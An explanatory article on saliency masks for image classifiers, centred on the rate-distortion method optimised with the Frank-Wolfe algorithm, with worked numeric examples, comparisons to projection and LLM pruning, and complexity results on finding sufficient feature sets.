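# Saliency masks optimised with Frank-Wolfe and what their fidelity scores show

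## What a saliency mask is and what it is meant to explain

A saliency mask is a set of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each input feature of a machine-learning model. It marks the few features the model needs to give the same output when all the others are replaced. Researchers compute such masks mostly for image classifiers, where the features are pixels and the mask can be viewed as a picture. An image classifier, now nearly always a neural network, takes the pixel values of a photograph and returns a score for each class, such as "beagle" or "strawberry". Developers train it by adjusting its parameters until the right classes get high scores on a large set of labelled photographs, usually ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. An explanation of a single decision normally concerns the class score, which is the score of the class that the classifier predicted.

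A class score does not show which pixels it depends on. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, give the example of a dataset in which only the polar bear photographs contain snow. A classifier can reach 100 percent accuracy on that class by detecting snow and ignoring the bear. Accuracy measured on the same dataset would not reveal this, but a mask that kept the snow and removed the bear might.

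### Mask, fill, rate and distortion

A standard classifier accepts only complete images, so removed pixels must be replaced, and the replacement is called the fill. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, considered a constant colour, random noise and a blurred copy of the image as fills, and later researchers added generated content. A mask value of 1 keeps the original pixel, and a value of 0 replaces it with the fill. Values in between mix the two, so with a noise fill, 0.7 gives 70 percent original pixel and 30 percent noise. The rate is the sum of all mask values and measures the size of the mask. The distortion is the squared change in the class score that the fill causes, averaged over the fills that could have been drawn.

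Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta (2021), in *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe*, describe the task as a game between two people. Alice has a picture that a classifier labels "monkey". Bob has the classifier but not the picture, and Alice may send him only a limited number of pixels. Bob fills in the rest at random and runs the classifier, so Alice does best to send the pixels that mattered most for "monkey". Shrink the picture to nine pixels and suppose that she sends three. Her mask has three ones and six zeros, and its rate is 3. If the original picture scores 0.9 for "monkey" and two of Bob's random fills score 0.8 and 0.6, the squared changes are 0.01 and 0.09, and the distortion estimated from these two tries is 0.05. A poorer choice of three pixels would have the same rate and a higher distortion. (A mask with the value 0.5 on six pixels also has rate 3, although it keeps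 no pixel whole, so the rate is a count of pixels only when the mask values lie close to 0 or 1.)

No fill is entirely neutral. Dabkowski and Gal point out that a patch of constant green may count as evidence for grass, which could raise the score of a class that often appears with grass, such as "giraffe". A set of pixels is therefore sufficient only under a stated fill. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) likewise state in *What Pixels Are Enough?* that the regions they find are sufficient only with the replacement content used in the search.

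### Sensitivity, sufficiency and necessity

People use heatmaps, the coloured overlays that most explanation methods produce, to answer three questions that are easy to confuse. Sensitivity is about whether a small change to a pixel, such as making it slightly brighter, would change the score. Sufficiency is about which pixels are enough to keep the output when all the others are removed. Necessity is about which pixels can't be removed without losing the output.

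The older heatmaps measure how sensitive the class score is to each pixel. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) took the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel value and plotted its magnitude, using the largest value among the colour channels. This is very fast because it needs only one backward pass through the network. Fong and Vedaldi object that such a map cannot be read as saliency even in the simplest case, a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The derivative with respect to a pixel is just its weight, so the map is identical for every photograph.

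Sensitivity and sufficiency also highlight different regions in photographs that contain several objects of one class. In a photograph of a basket of strawberries, an example from Trędowicz and colleagues, sensitivity-based maps highlight all the berries because each one affects the score. The masks that Trędowicz and colleagues optimise for sufficiency cover only one berry or a few, because keeping the mask small excludes the rest.

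Suppose a classifier's strawberry score is 1 − 0.2^k when k berries are visible, which gives 0.8 for one berry, 0.96 for two and 0.992 for three. In a photograph of three berries, covering any one of them lowers the score from 0.992 to 0.96, so every berry affects the score. If the classifier answers "strawberry" whenever the score exceeds 0.5, any single berry is sufficient for that answer but none is necessary, because the answer changes only when all three are covered.

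How many berries a mask must keep depends on how much of the score it has to preserve. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) sets this amount with a parameter δ. A set is δ-sufficient if the classifier retains at least the fraction δ of its original confidence when only that set remains. In the strawberry example, one berry is enough at δ = 0.8, two are needed at δ = 0.9, and all three are needed at δ = 1. Distortion measures how much the score changes instead of applying a threshold. The squared change is about 0.037 with one berry and about 0.001 with two.

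*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) defines a feature's value as necessary if changing that feature alone can change the output, and as sufficient if the output stays the same however the other features vary. Dabkowski and Gal define two kinds of image region: the smallest sufficient region, which alone allows a confident classification, and the smallest destroying region, whose removal prevents one. In their photograph of several seals, the sufficient region is tiny and covers parts of one seal's face with its whiskers. The classifier is still more than 90 percent confident of "seal", although a person would struggle to recognise what remains. The destroying region is much larger because it must cover the evidence from all the seals.

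This also happens in photographs that don't show several animals or berries. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) searched for minimal sets of image patches that suffice for a confident classification, and found about two per image when the sets could not overlap and about five when they could share one patch. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes images in which a small patch was enough to classify the object, yet removing that patch did not reduce the classifier's confidence. A pixel outside a sufficient mask may therefore still have contributed to the score, and another mask of the same size could have included it. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) treats the search for sufficient pixels and the search for necessary pixels as separate optimisation problems.

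### Early mask methods, 2017 to 2019

Before 2017, researchers had measured how a network's class score changed when they covered parts of an image, but they mostly used fixed patches or covered one segment at a time. Fong and Vedaldi instead learned the mask by gradient descent, on an objective that adds a penalty for size to the class score of the altered image. Their "deletion game" looks for the smallest region whose removal makes the score fall sharply, and their "preservation game" looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high. In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the deletion mask selected a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi edited the image by hand and confirmed that removing the spoon lowered the score more than removing the jar. They suspected that ImageNet's chocolate sauce pictures contain more spoons than jars, and some of the images they looked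 at supported this. They also had to force their masks to be smooth and coarse, because an unrestricted search tends to find patterns that merely disrupt the network.

Dabkowski and Gal, working at the same time, trained a second network to output the mask in one pass. Their objective favours masks for which the class score stays high when only the masked region remains and falls when that region is removed.

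Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) introduced sufficient input subsets in *What made you do this?* (AISTATS 2019). These are separate sets of features, each of which is enough on its own to support the classifier's decision. The search uses only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients. It repeatedly removes the feature whose removal lowers the score least, until none are left. It then restores features, starting with the last one removed, until the score passes the decision threshold. The restored features form one sufficient subset. The procedure masks that subset and repeats the search on the remaining features, stopping when they no longer support the decision. Carter and colleagues prove that if the score is the maximum of several separate detectors, a kind of logical OR, the procedure returns one subset per detector. If the score is the minimum, a kind of AND, it returns a single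 subset that combines them all. The collection as a whole is also necessary for the decision, although its individual subsets are not, because the classifier no longer reaches the decision when all of them are masked.

Fong and Vedaldi's objective adds together a class score, a mask size and a measure of smoothness, using adjustable weights. These quantities share no common unit, and masks found with different weights are hard to compare. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, instead fixed the area of the mask in advance and looked for the mask of that area with the highest class score. They repeated this for six areas between 5 and 80 percent of the image and reported the smallest that retained the score of the full photograph. In one of their examples, a mask that preserved about 15 percent of the image scored higher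 than the whole image, a result their objective favours because it maximises the class score.

*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) defined relevance by the expected change in the score over random fills. The terms rate and distortion come from lossy data compression, where a short description should allow a close reconstruction. The distortion is squared, so a mask that raises the classifier's score above its original value is penalised as much as one that lowers it by the same amount. The paper's method, rate-distortion explanation (RDE), still balanced the mask's size, or rate, against distortion with an adjustable weight. In 2021, Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta replaced that weight with a fixed limit on the rate and searched for masks within the limit using the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a method for constrained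 optimisation.

### Masks for one image and masks from a second network

All of these methods except Dabkowski and Gal's optimise a separate mask for each input. Trędowicz and colleagues report about 40 seconds per image for a search of 2,000 steps on one graphics card. Dabkowski and Gal's masking network processed more than a hundred images per second in 2017, which is thousands of times faster, although the hardware and the networks differ. A mask that a second network produces in this way is called an amortised mask, because the optimisation is done in advance, when that network is trained. In Dabkowski and Gal's ImageNet experiment, this training used 250,000 images.

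Dabkowski and Gal argue that training a network to produce masks is not only faster than searching for a mask on each image but also less prone to overfitting, because a network trained on many images has to learn the classifier's general behaviour. But the network can also learn to ignore part of its input. Theirs receives the image and the class to explain, and when they always supplied the correct class, it learned to ignore the class and mask the dominant object every time. They fixed this by supplying a wrong class in 30 percent of cases and penalising any mask the network produced for those. An amortised mask therefore reflects both the classifier and whatever the masking network has learned about where objects usually are.

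*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* (Phang, Park and Geras, 2020) distinguishes between amortised methods that train the masking network against one fixed classifier and those that train it against a changing pool of classifiers. Using a pool tends to improve how well the masks locate objects. However, the paper notes that this approach looks for regions that any hypothetical classifier could use, and may be inadequate for interpreting a particular one. A per-input mask is optimised directly for one image, one classifier and one choice of fill, without a masking network.

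### Decision preservation and faithfulness

Decision preservation, or fidelity, is how closely the classifier's output on the masked and filled input matches its output on the original. Anyone with access to the classifier can measure it, and low distortion is one form of fidelity. Faithfulness means that the explanation correctly identifies what the model relied on.

Writers on the subject do not always separate preservation from faithfulness. Fong and Vedaldi define an explanation's faithfulness as how accurately it predicts the classifier's responses. Carter and colleagues call their method entirely faithful to any model because it only points to information that suffices for the decision and does not try to summarise the model's internal operations. In both usages, good preservation meets most of the requirements for faithfulness.

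On the stricter meaning, preserving the classifier's output is not enough to make a mask an explanation. Poor preservation does count against an explanation. If someone claims that a region was enough for the decision, and the score collapses when only that region remains, the claim is false for that fill. Good preservation is harder to interpret. Suppose a classifier answers "polar bear" if it detects either a bear or snow, and a photograph shows both. A mask that keeps the bear can preserve the output as well as one that keeps an equally large patch of snow. A reader given the first mask would conclude that the classifier recognises bears, while a reader given the second would conclude that it recognises snow. Neither would learn that it responds to both, and they could not use the fidelity scores to choose between the masks because the scores would be equal.

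The measurement also uses an altered image, and Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi's example with the higher score shows that the alteration can change how strongly the classifier responds. Even when two scores match, the network may have computed them in different ways. Distortion depends only on inputs and scores, so two networks that agree on every possible input have the same distortion for every mask, even if their internal workings have little in common. Fong and Vedaldi acknowledge this limit, separating what a network has learned to do from how it does it and directing their method mainly at the former.

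A mask also doesn't show what the network detected at the places it marks. In *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis on explaining vision models, Fel (2024) considers this a possible reason why heatmaps had helped users so little in complex cases. The mask on the seal's face covers whiskers, fur and the outline of a head, and the classifier may have responded to any of them.

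## Choosing the mask with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm

The 2021 method of Macdonald and colleagues looks for the mask with the lowest distortion within a given size limit.

### The distortion formula

The distortion of a mask s is

D(s) = E[(Φ(x) − Φ(s⊙x + (1−s)⊙n))²]

Here x is the original input, Φ(x) is the classifier's score for it, and n is the fill, a random input of the same size as x. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication feature by feature, so s⊙x + (1−s)⊙n is the mixture of original and fill given by the mask s. E is the average over the random fills. (The letter n also stands for the number of features, as in [0,1]ⁿ, the set of all masks with n values between 0 and 1.) In the experiments of Macdonald and colleagues, Φ is the score of the predicted class before the softmax, the final operation that turns class scores into probabilities.

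A classifier with four features illustrates the formula. Let the input be x = (1, 1, 1, 1), the fill be 0 everywhere, and the score be Φ = max(x₁x₂, x₃x₄). The classifier responds to either features 1 and 2 together or features 3 and 4 together, much like one that outputs "polar bear" for either a bear or snow. The original score is 1. Because the fill is fixed, there is nothing to average over, and the masked input equals the mask. The mask (1, 1, 0, 0) gives a score of 1 and a distortion of 0. The mask (1, 0, 1, 0) has the same rate, 2, but it keeps only one feature from each pair, so the score drops to 0 and the distortion is 1.

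*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) generalises the formula to allow measures of change other than the squared difference, and masks that act on a representation of the input other than its raw values. The approach then works for audio and physical simulations of cities as well as images.

### A penalty on size or a limit on size

In their 2019 paper, Macdonald and colleagues began with a different problem: find the smallest set of features whose distortion stays below a chosen value. Checking every set is out of the question. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard dataset of small greyscale images, has 784 pixels, and there are more than 10¹²⁰ ways to choose 100 of them. They therefore allowed fractional mask values and minimised

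D(s) + λ‖s‖₁ subject to s in [0,1]ⁿ

where ‖s‖₁ is the rate. (Their D also carries a factor of ½, which changes the meaning of λ but not the ranking of masks of equal size.) The weight λ sets how much distortion the search will accept to make the mask smaller. They used λ = 0.5 for MNIST and λ = 0.05 for STL-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes, and tuned their settings on a single image from each dataset.

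A user who chooses λ learns the size of the mask only after the optimisation has finished, and some sizes may be impossible to get with any λ. In the four-feature example, using D without the factor of ½, the mask with the lowest penalised total is empty when λ is above about 0.54. Below that value, the best mask keeps one of the two pairs, with mask values of at least 0.82. Its rate is then at least 1.63, so a mask of rate 1 is not the best for any λ.

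The 2021 version uses a constraint instead:

minimise D(s) subject to ‖s‖₁ ≤ k and s in [0,1]ⁿ

The user chooses k, a whole number from 1 to n − 1, because with k = n the mask can keep everything and the distortion is 0. Minimising the mask's size under a limit on distortion would be harder, because the masks with acceptable distortion do not form a convex set. Macdonald and colleagues compared the penalised and constrained versions. On MNIST, the penalised mask most resembled the constrained masks with k = 100. On STL-10, the closest match was k = 2,000, out of 150,528 features per photograph (224 × 224 pixels in three colour channels).

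The limit on the rate allows the search to keep fractions of features. At k = 1, the best masks in the four-feature example are (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5), each with a distortion of 0.5625. Keeping any one feature whole gives a distortion of 1, but someone who must name a single feature cannot use the fractional masks.

Later mask methods have combined constraints and penalties. *SSplain* (2025) explains classifiers for retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature infants. It constrains the mask's sparsity and keeps its values between 0 and 1. It also adds a weighted penalty to make the mask smooth, so that the marked blood vessels form continuous segments.

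### Estimating the distortion of a neural network

Computing the average in D exactly is generally impossible for a neural network. Estimating it from random fills would mean running the network many times for each mask in the search. Both versions of the method instead use assumed density filtering, which tracks the mean and variance of the signal through the network layer by layer.

The mean and variance of the score are all that the distortion requires, because

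D(s) = (Φ(x) − mean score)² + variance of the score

Bob's two random fills in the earlier example scored 0.8 and 0.6, so their mean is 0.7 and their variance is 0.01. The original score was 0.9, so the distortion is 0.2² + 0.01 = 0.05, the same as in the direct calculation.

The fill is Gaussian noise, so its values follow a bell curve, and Macdonald and colleagues estimate its mean and variance from the training images. If a pixel has value x and mask value s, and its fill has mean m and variance v, the masked pixel has mean s·x + (1−s)·m and variance (1−s)²·v. A fully kept pixel (s = 1) therefore has no variance, and one with s = 0.7 has 9 percent of the fill's variance.

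The method then passes these means and variances through the network. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up. If the inputs are Gaussian, so is the output, and exact formulas give its mean and variance. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces every negative value with 0, so its output is not Gaussian even when its input is. For example, if the input is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, half of the outputs are exactly 0, the mean is about 0.40 and the variance about 0.34. At every ReLU layer, the method treats the output as a Gaussian with the same mean and variance and passes it on to the next layer.

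A second approximation simplifies correlations, such as those between neighbouring pixels, because a full table of them for an STL-10 photograph would need about 23 billion entries. The simpler version ignores correlations and tracks only the variance of each value. The other version summarises the correlations with 30 patterns from the training data, which requires about 4.5 million numbers. In the 2019 paper, both versions gave similar maps for a handwritten digit, but the version with correlations showed finer detail in a dog's face.

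The search therefore minimises an approximation of D. The relevance ordering test used to evaluate the masks draws actual random fills, 512 per image for MNIST and 64 for STL-10, so errors in the approximation can't improve a mask's test score.

### How the algorithm takes a step

Most optimisation in machine learning uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves against the gradient. When the solution must satisfy a constraint, a step can land outside the permitted set. Projected gradient descent then moves back to the nearest permitted point. The Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956, stays within the set at every step, so it needs no projection.

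Each step starts by computing the gradient of D at the current mask. For each feature, the gradient gives the rate at which the distortion changes as that feature's mask value rises. A negative number means that keeping more of the feature would lower the distortion. Automatic differentiation, which is also used to train networks, computes all of these numbers together.

The linear minimisation oracle then finds the mask v in the permitted set with the smallest inner product with the gradient, which is the sum of each mask value times its gradient entry. This would be the best mask if D were a linear function with that gradient everywhere. A linear function on a flat-sided set reaches its minimum at a corner, and the corners of this set are the masks with at most k ones and zeros everywhere else. So the oracle only has to set the k features with the most negative gradient entries to 1, or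 all the features with negative entries if there are fewer than k.

Since the gradient describes D reliably only near the current mask, the algorithm does not jump all the way to the corner. It moves part of the way, to

s + η(v − s)

where the step size η lies between 0 and 1. Both s and v satisfy the constraints, and the permitted set contains every point on the line between them, so the new mask satisfies the constraints too.

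The basic step size at step t is 1/√(t+1), which starts at about 0.71 and falls to 0.30 at step 10 and 0.10 at step 100. Early steps can overshoot and increase the distortion. To prevent this, Macdonald and colleagues use a monotone rule, 2^(−r)/√(t+1), in their main experiments. The algorithm raises the whole number r, halving the step each time, until the distortion falls. It keeps this r for the next step, so r never decreases.

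The algorithm uses the Frank-Wolfe gap, the inner product of s − v with the gradient, to decide when to stop. The gap is the fall in distortion that the linear approximation predicts for a full move to the corner. Lacoste-Julien (2016) notes in *Convergence Rate of Frank-Wolfe for Non-Convex Objectives* that the gap is a by-product of each step, because the algorithm has already computed the gradient and the corner. Macdonald and colleagues stop when the gap falls below 10⁻⁷ or after 2,000 steps.

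This threshold seems stricter than necessary. On MNIST at high values of k, every version of the algorithm reached the 2,000-step limit before meeting the threshold. Yet in an example with k = 150, the masks after 50 steps looked the same as those after 200. Macdonald and colleagues say that a mask of this quality takes seconds to compute.

### Three steps on the four-feature example

Let k = 2 and start from the mask s = (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3), which has a rate of 1.5. The mask values for features 1 and 2 have a product of 0.20 and those for features 3 and 4 a product of 0.09, so the score is 0.20 and the distortion is (1 − 0.20)² = 0.64.

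The gradient entry for feature 1 is −2 × (1 − 0.20) × 0.4 = −0.64, and the entry for feature 2 is −2 × (1 − 0.20) × 0.5 = −0.80. Small changes to features 3 and 4 do not affect the larger product, so their entries are 0. The full gradient is (−0.64, −0.80, 0, 0), and the oracle returns the corner (1, 1, 0, 0). The gap is 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.80.

With a step size of 1/√2, or about 0.707, the algorithm moves to roughly (0.854, 0.824, 0.088, 0.088). The linear approximation predicts that the distortion will fall by 0.707 × 0.80, or about 0.57. It actually falls by 0.55, to about 0.088. The oracle returns the same corner at the next two steps:

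| Step | Step size | Mask after the step | Distortion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (0.500, 0.400, 0.300, 0.300) | 0.640 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.707 | (0.854, 0.824, 0.088, 0.088) | 0.088 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.577 | (0.938, 0.926, 0.037, 0.037) | 0.017 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 0.500 | (0.969, 0.963, 0.019, 0.019) | 0.004 | 0.009 |

The starting mask makes up 29 percent of the mixture after one step, 12 percent after two and 6 percent after three. The rest is the corner (1, 1, 0, 0). Masks from this algorithm tend towards zeros and ones whenever the oracle keeps returning the same corner.

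The algorithm leaves out features 3 and 4 only because the starting mask happened to favour the other pair. Starting from (0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.4), the same calculation leads to (0, 0, 1, 1).

### A convex set but not a convex objective

Frank-Wolfe is not guaranteed to find the best possible mask, even though it is often described as a method for convex optimisation. That guarantee would require both the set of allowed masks and the objective to be convex, and in this problem only the set is.

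A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The set of permitted masks is convex, so every Frank-Wolfe step stays within it. A function is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never falls below the graph. Any local minimum of a convex function on a convex set is also a global minimum.

The distortion is not convex in general. In the four-feature example, the masks (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) both have a distortion of 0. If the distortion were convex, it would be at most 0 at their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). But both products there are 0.25, and the distortion is (1 − 0.25)² = 0.5625.

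The starting point also matters because all the gradient entries are 0 at s = (0, 0, 0, 0), where raising one feature of a pair achieves nothing while the other is missing. The oracle finds no negative entries, the gap is 0, and the algorithm stops immediately with a distortion of 1, the worst possible value. An introductory text, *The Frank-Wolfe algorithm* (2023), calls any point with a gap of 0 either "locally optimal" or "first-order critical". Only "first-order critical" fits here, since slightly raising both features of a pair would lower the distortion. The 2019 method started with every mask value at 0.2. This avoids the empty mask, but on MNIST the starting mask would have a rate of about 157, which is too large for a constrained search with k = 100.

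The gap also means less here than in a convex problem, where it is an upper limit on how far the current value lies above the minimum (*Stochastic Frank-Wolfe for Constrained Finite-Sum Minimization*, 2020). For non-convex objectives, *Conditional Gradient Methods* (2022) describes the gap as a local property, generally unrelated to the distance from the global minimum. A mask with a tiny gap is nearly stationary, but a much better mask may exist.

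### SparseFW and the convex version of the problem

A method for shrinking language models, in which almost the same problem is convex, makes a useful comparison. Roux, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Greedy, Just Relax! Pruning LLMs via Frank-Wolfe*, use masks to decide which of a model's weights to keep. Their method, SparseFW, works on one layer at a time and looks for a mask M that minimises

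‖WX − (M⊙W)X‖²

where W contains the layer's weights and X contains sample inputs to the layer. The formula measures how much the layer's output changes when the mask removes weights. The permitted set and the oracle are the same as for saliency masks.

The objective is convex because it sums the squared changes in the output of a single linear layer, and that output changes linearly with the mask. SparseFW can therefore get as close as desired to the minimum of its fractional problem by taking more steps, with a step size of 2/(t+2) at step t. A saliency mask, by contrast, acts on the input of a whole network, and its effect passes through many non-linear layers before it reaches the score.

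A pruned model must either keep or drop each weight, so SparseFW finishes by setting the k largest mask values to 1 and the rest to 0. In an experiment on the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the fractional mask improved steadily after a brief initial setback, but the rounded mask got worse at first and never fully caught up. Frank-Wolfe's convergence guarantee covers the fractional mask, and the proof by Roux and colleagues includes a separate rounding error that extra steps do not remove.

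SparseFW reduced the error of individual layers by up to 80 percent compared with Wanda, a simpler method that scores each weight by its size multiplied by the size of its inputs, but this did not reliably improve the language model as a whole. Roux and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. When SparseFW was free to choose every weight, perplexity was worse than with Wanda in ten of twelve combinations of model and pruning pattern. For Gemma-2-9B with 60 percent of its weights removed, perplexity was 18.25 with SparseFW and 16.46 with Wanda. It fell to 14.83 when they used Wanda's highest-ranked weights to fill up to 90 percent of the places in the mask and let SparseFW choose only the rest.

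They attribute this to a mismatch between a layer's error and the model's performance. Even when the objective is convex, a better optimiser helps only to the extent that the objective measures what the user cares about. The same limit applies to distortion and saliency masks.

### Away steps and lazy steps

Macdonald and colleagues also tested versions of Frank-Wolfe that aim to converge in fewer steps or with less computation per step. The basic algorithm can only move towards corners, so it reduces a bad corner's share of the mask slowly. Suppose the current mask in the four-feature example is (0.7, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3), a mixture of 70 percent (1, 1, 0, 0) and 30 percent (0, 0, 1, 1). A basic step of size 0.1 towards (1, 1, 0, 0) only reduces the share of the other corner from 30 to 27 percent. Away-step Frank-Wolfe keeps a list of the corners that make up the current mask and can also move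 away from one of them. In this example, a single away step can remove (0, 0, 1, 1) altogether.

The lazy version makes fewer calls to the oracle by storing corners from earlier steps and reusing one if it is expected to give enough progress. It calls the oracle only when no stored corner meets that test. Macdonald and colleagues also combined lazy and away steps.

On MNIST, all of these versions produced similar masks. The away-step algorithm converged fastest for small k. Its advantage disappeared at higher k, where each stored corner has more non-zero values and the list takes more work to handle.

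*Improved algorithms and novel applications of the FrankWolfe.jl library* (Besançon, Designolle and colleagues, 2025) describes the current state of the library used in these experiments. Its default is now a blended pairwise method, which can shift weight directly from one stored corner to another, with a step size that adapts to the curvature of the objective. The 2025 paper also describes the saliency oracle slightly differently from the original paper, as always selecting exactly k features. When fewer than k features reduce the distortion, the corner chosen by such an oracle also includes features that increase it.

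### Ordering all the features

A mask optimised for 100 pixels may be a poor guide to the best 20 or the best 300. The relevance ordering test covers every size by keeping features in order of claimed relevance, randomising the rest, and recording how quickly the original output returns as more features are kept. Macdonald and colleagues therefore also tried to optimise the ordering itself.

They represent an ordering by a permutation matrix Π, a square table of zeros and ones with a single 1 in each row and each column. If p_k is a list of k ones followed by zeros, then Πp_k is the mask that keeps the first k features in the ordering. The objective is the average distortion over all sizes:

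minimise (1/(n−1)) × [D(Πp₁) + D(Πp₂) + … + D(Πp_(n−1))]

In the four-feature example, the ordering 1, 2, 3, 4 has distortions of 1, 0 and 0 with its first one, two and three features kept, an average of 1/3. The ordering 1, 3, 2, 4 needs three features to complete a pair, so its distortions are 1, 1 and 0 and its average is 2/3. Eight of the 24 orderings start with a complete pair, and these have the lowest average.

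Frank-Wolfe needs a convex set, so the method also permits weighted averages of permutation matrices. These are the doubly stochastic matrices, whose entries are non-negative and add to 1 in every row and column. They form the Birkhoff polytope, whose corners are the permutation matrices. The objective remains non-convex. An equal mixture of the orderings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 3, 4, 1, 2 gives the mask (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) at k = 2, with the same distortion of 0.5625 as before.

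The oracle now has to assign each feature to its own place in the ordering so that the sum of the chosen entries in the gradient matrix is as small as possible. Assigning workers to jobs is the same type of problem, and the Hungarian method solves it exactly in time that grows as n³. For an MNIST digit, n³ is about 480 million. For an STL-10 photograph it is about 3.4 × 10¹⁵, and the matrix alone would need about 90 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Macdonald and colleagues computed orderings only for MNIST. They point out that storing the permutations separately would save memory, but each call to the oracle would still have to process a full matrix of gradients.

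Even on MNIST, the objective contains 783 distortions, one for each size. The stochastic version of Frank-Wolfe estimates the gradient from a random sample of sizes, 40 at a time in the main experiment. It uses the basic step size because a noisy estimate of the objective cannot reliably show whether a step has reduced it. Macdonald and colleagues also tried larger samples, which made almost no difference, and momentum, which carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps. The versions without momentum did best.

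### Averaging masks of several sizes

For photographs, Macdonald and colleagues used a substitute that takes less computation, the multi-rate mask. They solved the constrained problem separately for several values of k and averaged the resulting masks. A feature that appears in many of the masks gets a high average and is placed near the front of the ordering. For STL-10 they used 15 values of k from 2,000 to 50,000 (about a third of all features). The result is a ranking rather than a small set of pixels, so they display it in different colours to prevent confusion.

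Averaging works best if the larger masks contain the smaller ones. Suppose that the search on the four-feature example returns (1, 1, 0, 0) for k = 2 and (1, 0, 1, 1) for k = 3. Both have a distortion of 0. Their average is (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which ranks feature 1 first and leaves the other three tied. If the tie is broken at random, the top two features fail to form a pair two times out of three. Macdonald and colleagues report that their masks for larger k mostly added features to those chosen at smaller k, so the separate searches seem to have found compatible solutions on their images. A classifier with several equally good sets of evidence would be a harder test of this compatibility.

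### What Frank-Wolfe adds over projection

Saliency masks weaken the usual argument for Frank-Wolfe, which is that projecting onto the permitted set can be slow while the oracle is fast, because projection onto this set is fast too. Das Gupta, Kumar and Xiao (2010), in *L1 Projections with Box Constraints*, proposed a projection algorithm that runs in time proportional to n, even in the worst case. Macdonald and colleagues used a simpler version based on sorting, which takes on the order of n log n operations, compared with n log k for the oracle. For an STL-10 photograph and k = 2,000, that is only about 1.6 times as many operations as the oracle, ignoring constant factors. Both take much less computation than the gradient, which requires running a deep network forwards and backwards.

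More general comparisons also give no reason to expect linear minimisation to be much faster than projection here. *Complexity of Linear Minimization and Projection on Some Sets* (2021) compares the computation each requires for several types of set, because the intuition in favour of linear minimisation needs quantitative support. *High-precision linear minimization is no slower than projection* (2025) proves that, for any closed and bounded convex set, one projection and one multiplication can solve the linear minimisation problem to high precision. Linear minimisation therefore need not be slower than projection, but the result does not show that it will be much faster.

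Exact control over the mask's size is a clear improvement on the 2019 method, but it comes from the constraint, not from Frank-Wolfe. Projected gradient descent enforces the same limit, and Macdonald and colleagues ran it on the same problem. They write that multi-rate masks are possible only because Frank-Wolfe solves the constrained problem efficiently, yet they also report multi-rate masks computed with projected gradient descent.

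The use of corners is specific to Frank-Wolfe. Each step moves towards a corner, which is a definite choice of at most k features, so a search that starts at a corner and stops after a few steps yields a mixture of a few such choices. Only experiments can show whether this lowers the masks' distortion, and the difference was small on MNIST and larger on STL-10.

Frank-Wolfe has its clearest advantage on the ordering problem. Macdonald and colleagues knew of no exact projection method designed for the Birkhoff polytope. An approximate method exists, but its running time depends on a constant the user does not know in advance, so they left projected gradient descent out of the ordering experiments. Frank-Wolfe can use the Hungarian method on this polytope, but the cubic running time limited the experiments to images of 784 pixels.

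## What theory guarantees about the mask that is found

Measuring a mask's distortion does not show whether a smaller or better mask exists. Complexity results suggest that no fast algorithm can determine this for every network, and Frank-Wolfe's convergence theory guarantees a much weaker property than optimality.

### The smallest sufficient set is hard to find

Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, analysed classifiers whose features and output are all either 0 or 1. (The journal version is *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (2021).) They call a set S of features δ-relevant for an input x if

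P(Φ(y) = Φ(x) | y_S = x_S) ≥ δ

where y is a random input that agrees with x on S and has a fair coin flip for every other feature. Here δ is a probability, not a share of the original confidence. With a 0-or-1 output, the squared change in the score is 1 if the output flips and 0 if it does not. A set is therefore δ-relevant exactly when its distortion under this fill is at most 1 − δ.

One of their examples is a classifier that outputs 1 if features 1 and 2 are both 1, or if feature 3 is 0. For the input (1, 1, 1), the output is 1. Suppose the features that aren't kept are set by fair coin flips. Keeping features 1 and 2 then preserves the output with probability 1, keeping only feature 1 with probability 0.75, and keeping nothing with probability 0.625. Keeping only feature 3 lowers the probability to 0.25, because the output is then 1 only if features 1 and 2 both come up 1. Adding a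 feature can therefore make a set worse, so a search doesn't necessarily get closer to sufficiency with each feature it adds.

Wäldchen and colleagues prove that deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete for any δ of at least 0.5 and below 1. NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, even if finding one may take very long. PP contains problems that amount to deciding whether more than half of all possible cases have some property, which may require an enormous count. NP^PP combines the two difficulties, since there are very many candidate sets and checking even one of them is a PP problem. "Complete" means that the problem is in this class and is as hard as any other problem in it.

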